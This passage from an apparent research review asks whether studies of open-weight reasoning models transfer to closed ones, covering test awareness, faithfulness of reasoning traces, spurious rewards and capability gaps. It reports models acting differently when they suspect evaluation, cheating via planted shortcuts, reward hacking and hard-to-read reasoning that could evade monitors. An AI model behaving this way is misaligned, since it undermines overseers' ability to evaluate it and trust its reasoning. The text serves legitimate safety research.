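The models rarely mentioned a test. On 1,000 benchmark prompts with three responses each, between 0.2% and 6.1% of responses showed any sign of test awareness, and most of those signs were weak or ambiguous. The probe was also almost useless for predicting which responses would show them. In four of the six models, its correlation with the written signs was lower than that of random directions in the activations.

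The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Heidari and colleagues limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which would cut off many reasoning traces. The benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in topic and style, so the probe could be detecting some of those differences, although the matched pairs used to build it make this less likely.

With Olmo 3, the researchers could also see when test awareness appeared. The base model already distinguished tests from conversations to some extent, and fine-tuning sharpened the distinction. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the share of responses with written signs of awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 3.4% after fine-tuning and 6.1% in the finished Think model. Size may also matter, as *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are better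 at detecting tests.

Models mention tests more often when the request itself is suspicious. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, gave three open reasoning models harmful requests from HarmBench. A judge found signs of evaluation awareness in 22.9% of QwQ-32B's traces, 13.0% of Qwen3-32B's and 7.1% of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's. A typical remark was "Perhaps the user is testing my compliance with such requests."

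The researchers edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken test awareness and see whether this changed the models' behaviour. They then asked each model to carry out 150 harmful actions, such as forging a transcript from a real university. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Model | Unmodified | Awareness weakened | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
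| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

QwQ and the distilled model complied more when they were more aware of being tested, perhaps because they assumed that no one would be harmed. Qwen3 complied twice as often when it was less aware, which suggests that it had complied less because it suspected a test. A safety test could therefore make QwQ look more dangerous than it is and Qwen3 look safer than it is.

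The edits may also have weakened refusals for reasons unrelated to awareness. Qwen3's compliance rose at least slightly whichever direction the edits pushed awareness, which fits that explanation. On HarmBench itself, Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in how often the models carried out the request, though they suspect their judge was unreliable.

The same study also compared requests without editing the models' weights. When the request named "Test University" instead of a real university, compliance rose from 36.2% to 69.7% for QwQ, from 20.1% to 37.5% for Qwen3 and from 12.0% to 20.8% for the distilled model. An obviously invented setting can nearly double the rate of misconduct. This is a good reason to be cautious about the blackmail results, because the conveniently timed affair and deadline in that scenario may also look invented.

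A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only weak links in open models between detecting a test and acting differently because of it, although it examined behaviour in depth in just one model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash identified its coding task as a benchmark but kept looking for the answer.

A model can detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning trace, so removing the traces that mention a test is not enough to make an evaluation trustworthy. Researchers can check other methods on a model whose behaviour is known in advance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) provides one, trained to act differently when tested without mentioning the test.

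## Whether findings from open models hold for closed ones

The most capable reasoning models are closed, and outsiders can't retrain them, edit their traces or record their activations. Researchers who want to learn about these models from experiments on R1 or Qwen3 have to rely on an argument like this:

1. The model in the experiment is the model named in the paper.
2. Developers train open and closed models alike in the respects that affect the behaviour.
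3. The behaviour doesn't change much between the tested model's level of capability and the closed model's.
4. Closed models therefore behave in the same way.

Each premise is doubtful for at least some published studies. How much that matters depends on what the study claims.

### Which model an experiment tested

An open-weight model is a fixed set of numbers, so two groups can in principle test the same model. But many researchers don't run the weights themselves. Young ran the hint tests through OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies that host the models. Young set the sampling temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, which removes most of the chance variation but doesn't control how a host stores and runs the weights. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that hardware, software versions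 and quantization (storing weights at lower precision to save memory) can all change a model's behaviour.

The least faithful of the twelve models that Young labels "open-weight", ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, was probably closed. Young lists its size as undisclosed, but anyone who has a model's weights can count them.

Distilled models are a more common problem. Bogdan and colleagues' resampling, Venhoff and colleagues' steering and most of Yang and colleagues' recovery tests used distilled models, which never went through reinforcement learning themselves. This difference in training affects what the models write. Among models whose base versions almost never wrote "wait", Kou and colleagues found a median of 3.54 uses per 1,000 tokens after fine-tuning on reasoning traces and zero after reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model (zero-RL).

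A study of revision markers in a distilled model therefore mostly measures imitation. It can't show what reinforcement learning does, but it may still be relevant to closed models, whose developers may also fine-tune on traces, as DeepSeek did for R1.

With closed models, it is even harder to know exactly what is being tested. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to say whether numbers were prime. Performance changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions, and neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available, so nobody can repeat the test on them. A closed service may also add a hidden system prompt, filters or web search. A researcher who compares R1's weights with such a service can't tell whether a result came from the closed model or from one of these additions.

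### Whether developers train open and closed models alike

Developers of closed models keep most of their training recipes secret, and developers of open models differ in what they do and what they disclose. Young's faithfulness rates for open models spanned 50 percentage points, so there is no typical rate to apply to closed ones. The closest link between the two groups is gpt-oss, which OpenAI says it trained in stages similar to those for its closed o4-mini. Gpt-oss is therefore a better stand-in than R1 for OpenAI's closed models, but not necessarily for Anthropic's or Google's.

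The base model matters too, and research on Qwen shows that results from a single model family can be badly misleading. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, varying only the reward rule. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
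| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with even odds | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability that training appeared to add. Random and wrong-answer rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also repeated two published training methods that needed few or no correct answers. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others.

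One cause was a habit the Qwen model already had. It wrote Python code in about 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training, even with meaningless rewards, the share with code rose above 90%. If the accuracy of each kind of solution had stayed the same, this change would have had the following effect:

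before: 0.65 × 60.9% + 0.35 × 28.0% = 49.4%

after: 0.90 × 60.9% + 0.10 × 28.0% = 57.6%

That is a gain of about 8 points. Even if every solution had used code, accuracy would have reached only 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. So the habit can't explain the whole 21.4-point gain unless the solutions themselves also improved.

Random rewards should raise a response's probability as often as they lower it. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping, which can strengthen behaviors a model already tends to produce. If clipping ignores further changes once a token's probability has moved by a fifth of its starting value, a token at 5% can rise only to about 6%, while a token at 90% never reaches its upper limit, because that would be 108%. Clipping limits how far both tokens can fall, so over many random updates the more common token has the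 advantage.

Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the random-reward gains on Qwen and their absence on Llama, and its title suggests contaminated data as the cause. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on the correct answer changed Qwen's score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

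Contamination may not be the whole explanation either. Chen (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, proposes a model of reward errors in which random rewards can also help on uncontaminated tests. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on the same responses and random rewards. One had finished the first stage of base training, on 3,896 billion tokens, and the other had seen 5 billion more from the next stage. The training affected them differently, so about 0.1% more training text can change the result of reinforcement learning.

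Like these maths scores, cheating seems to depend on the base model. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it, unlike Qwen models of similar size. A researcher's conclusion about how readily reinforcement learning teaches models to cheat might therefore depend on which of the two they used. Outsiders don't know which of them, if either, the base models of GPT and Claude resemble.

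### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the capability gap in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open model on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag grows every day until a better open model appears. R1 was 130 days behind at release, the time since OpenAI had introduced o1.

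Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index since January. The gap in cybersecurity is larger. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

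These averages hide differences between tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. If the difference is real, open models are worse stand-ins for closed ones in long autonomous work, where misconduct could do more damage.

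The estimated lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated the lag at roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Public questions can end up in training data, so the private figure may be more accurate. None of these comparisons includes unreleased models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

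The relevant gap for the transfer argument is between the model in the experiment and the closed model someone wants to understand. The three-month figure applies to the best open model in December 2026, but much of the evidence about traces comes from R1, which was almost two years old by then, or from distilled models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

Equally capable models can also behave differently. R1 and o1 scored about the same on the 2024 AIME, but R1 did much worse in DeepSeek's own safety tests. Filters around o1 may explain some of that difference.

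Researchers have to check separately whether each behaviour changes with capability. Model size explained little of the variation in Young's faithfulness rates, so it is more reasonable to expect unfaithful traces from larger models too. Test awareness seems to increase with size, so rates from a 32-billion-parameter model probably understate it in the largest closed models. Results on how much a model relies on its trace transfer least well of the three, because they depend on how hard the question is for the model.

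### Where researchers tested both kinds

Hint tests offer the most direct comparison between open and closed models. Chua and Evans found that a closed Gemini reasoning model acknowledged a professor's influence 9 percentage points more often than R1. Chen and colleagues found that the closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 14 points less often than R1. R1's own rate differed by 20 points between the two studies, so how researchers ran the test made at least as much difference as whether the weights were public.

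Both studies found that open and closed reasoning models often fail to mention a hint that changed their answer. In Chua and Evans' tests, both kinds still mentioned such hints more often than ordinary models did.

Most evidence about unreadable reasoning in closed models comes from people with access to the raw traces. Kou and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Schoen and colleagues as finding that OpenAI's o3 developed hard-to-read terms that became more frequent during reinforcement learning. Language also drifted in open models when rewards depended only on answers, but it drifted differently. R1-Zero mixed languages, which a translator can fix, while o3 developed private shorthand. Someone who had studied only R1-Zero could have predicted that o3's language might drift, but would probably have built a monitor for mixed languages rather than shorthand.

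Findings about cheating also carry over only partly from open to closed models. In Prasad and colleagues' tests with planted shortcuts, open and closed agents all cheated. A warning made GPT-5.4 cheat much less often but didn't reduce DeepSeek V4 Pro's cheating. A developer who tested warnings only on DeepSeek V4 Pro would have dismissed a measure that helped with GPT-5.4.

Results seem to conflict on whether reasoning traces reveal cheating. The model that Chen and colleagues trained to exploit hints hardly ever mentioned them, while DeepSeek V4 Pro usually showed awareness of its shortcut in Prasad and colleagues' tests. The difference may come more from the tasks than from which company made the model, since building a program around a shortcut takes more reasoning than copying an answer letter from a hint. Running both tests on the same models would settle this.

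Closed models do better on average in broader safety comparisons. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on how they behave in difficult scenarios. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open models 3.41, and the nine lowest scores all belonged to open models. However, the open model gpt-oss-120b came seventh, which suggests that the gap comes from how much developers invest in safety training rather than from publishing the weights.

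*SciHazard* (2026), which tests responses to dangerous scientific requests, found that open models had a higher average harm score than closed models (1.41 compared with 0.94) and refused less often (44.0% of the time compared with 58.2%). With refusals excluded, the scores were close, at 2.63 for open models and 2.49 for closed ones, and closed models ranged from 1.78 for GPT-5.4 to 3.42 for Grok-4.1-Fast. A researcher would learn more about a model's answers from knowing which company trained it than from knowing whether its weights are public.

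### The best available window or a poor proxy

One argument for relying on open models is that many experiments can't be run on closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some interpretability and alignment research needs direct access to the parameters. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models can't support research on internal mechanisms at all. Outsiders who refused to generalise from open models would have to accept companies' own reports about closed ones, with no way to check them.

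Variety among open models can also help. If a behaviour appears in models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Ai2 despite their different data and rewards, it probably doesn't depend on one company's training recipe, and another company's model is more likely to share it. Where the open models differ, researchers can retrain them to find which part of the recipe is responsible. They could then ask a closed developer a specific question, such as whether a reward model takes the reasoning trace as input, instead of asking for the whole recipe.

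This argument is weaker because the open models are not all independent of one another. Olmo 3 learned partly from R1's and QwQ-32B's traces, and Qwen3 learned from QwQ-32B's. A habit that appears in several of these models may have a single origin, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence about a closed model with a different history. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing models with separate sources of reasoning data, but only if developers disclose those sources.

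Closed companies may also train in ways that open developers can't easily copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by using reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their users. This would reward a model for pleasing people, whereas R1-Zero was rewarded for correct maths and code. If the model learned to flatter users or hide unwelcome reasoning as a result, researchers would not discover this by studying R1-Zero.

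The argument against using open models as proxies is convincing for claims about how a particular closed model behaves. It is a much weaker reason to ignore open models, because the alternative is often no independent evidence. It also doesn't show that closed models are better research subjects in general, since their developers can change or withdraw them before anyone repeats an experiment.

### Which findings carry over

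Findings that a behavior is possible carry over best, because they need the fewest assumptions. Michaelov and colleagues consider open and closed models equally suitable for such existence proofs. A counterexample from one model is enough to refute a general claim, however that model was trained. Macar and colleagues, for instance, used transplanted traces to refute the idea that a hint can influence an answer only if the trace mentions it. Their result doesn't show that Claude or GPT does the same thing, but a company that relies on reading traces can no longer assume that its model doesn't.

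Some results follow from the training formula, so they hold for any company that uses it. For example, GRPO can't learn from a group of responses that all receive the same reward. But outsiders often don't know whether a closed company uses the same formula.

Comparisons between training stages are less certain but can still be useful, especially if the results agree across several model families. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more specification gaming after reasoning training in every pair of open models they tested. It is reasonable to expect an increase in a closed model too, but its size varied too widely among the open pairs to predict.

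Findings that a behavior doesn't occur transfer poorly to other models. Kou and colleagues found that zero-RL rarely introduces "wait", but they found this in older base models whose outputs lacked the word. All four Qwen3.5 base models they tested already used it, between 0.93 and 1.96 times per 1,000 tokens. The finding may therefore not apply to the next generation of the same open family, and applying it to a closed model would be a guess.

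Rates and rankings transfer least well to closed models. R1's acknowledgement rate varied widely with the model version, the prompts and the judge, and using any one figure as an estimate for a closed model adds uncertainty about how that model was trained. The test is easier to transfer than its result. Young released the prompts, code and model outputs, so a closed-model developer with access to its model's raw traces could run the same hints and judges and publish the rate.
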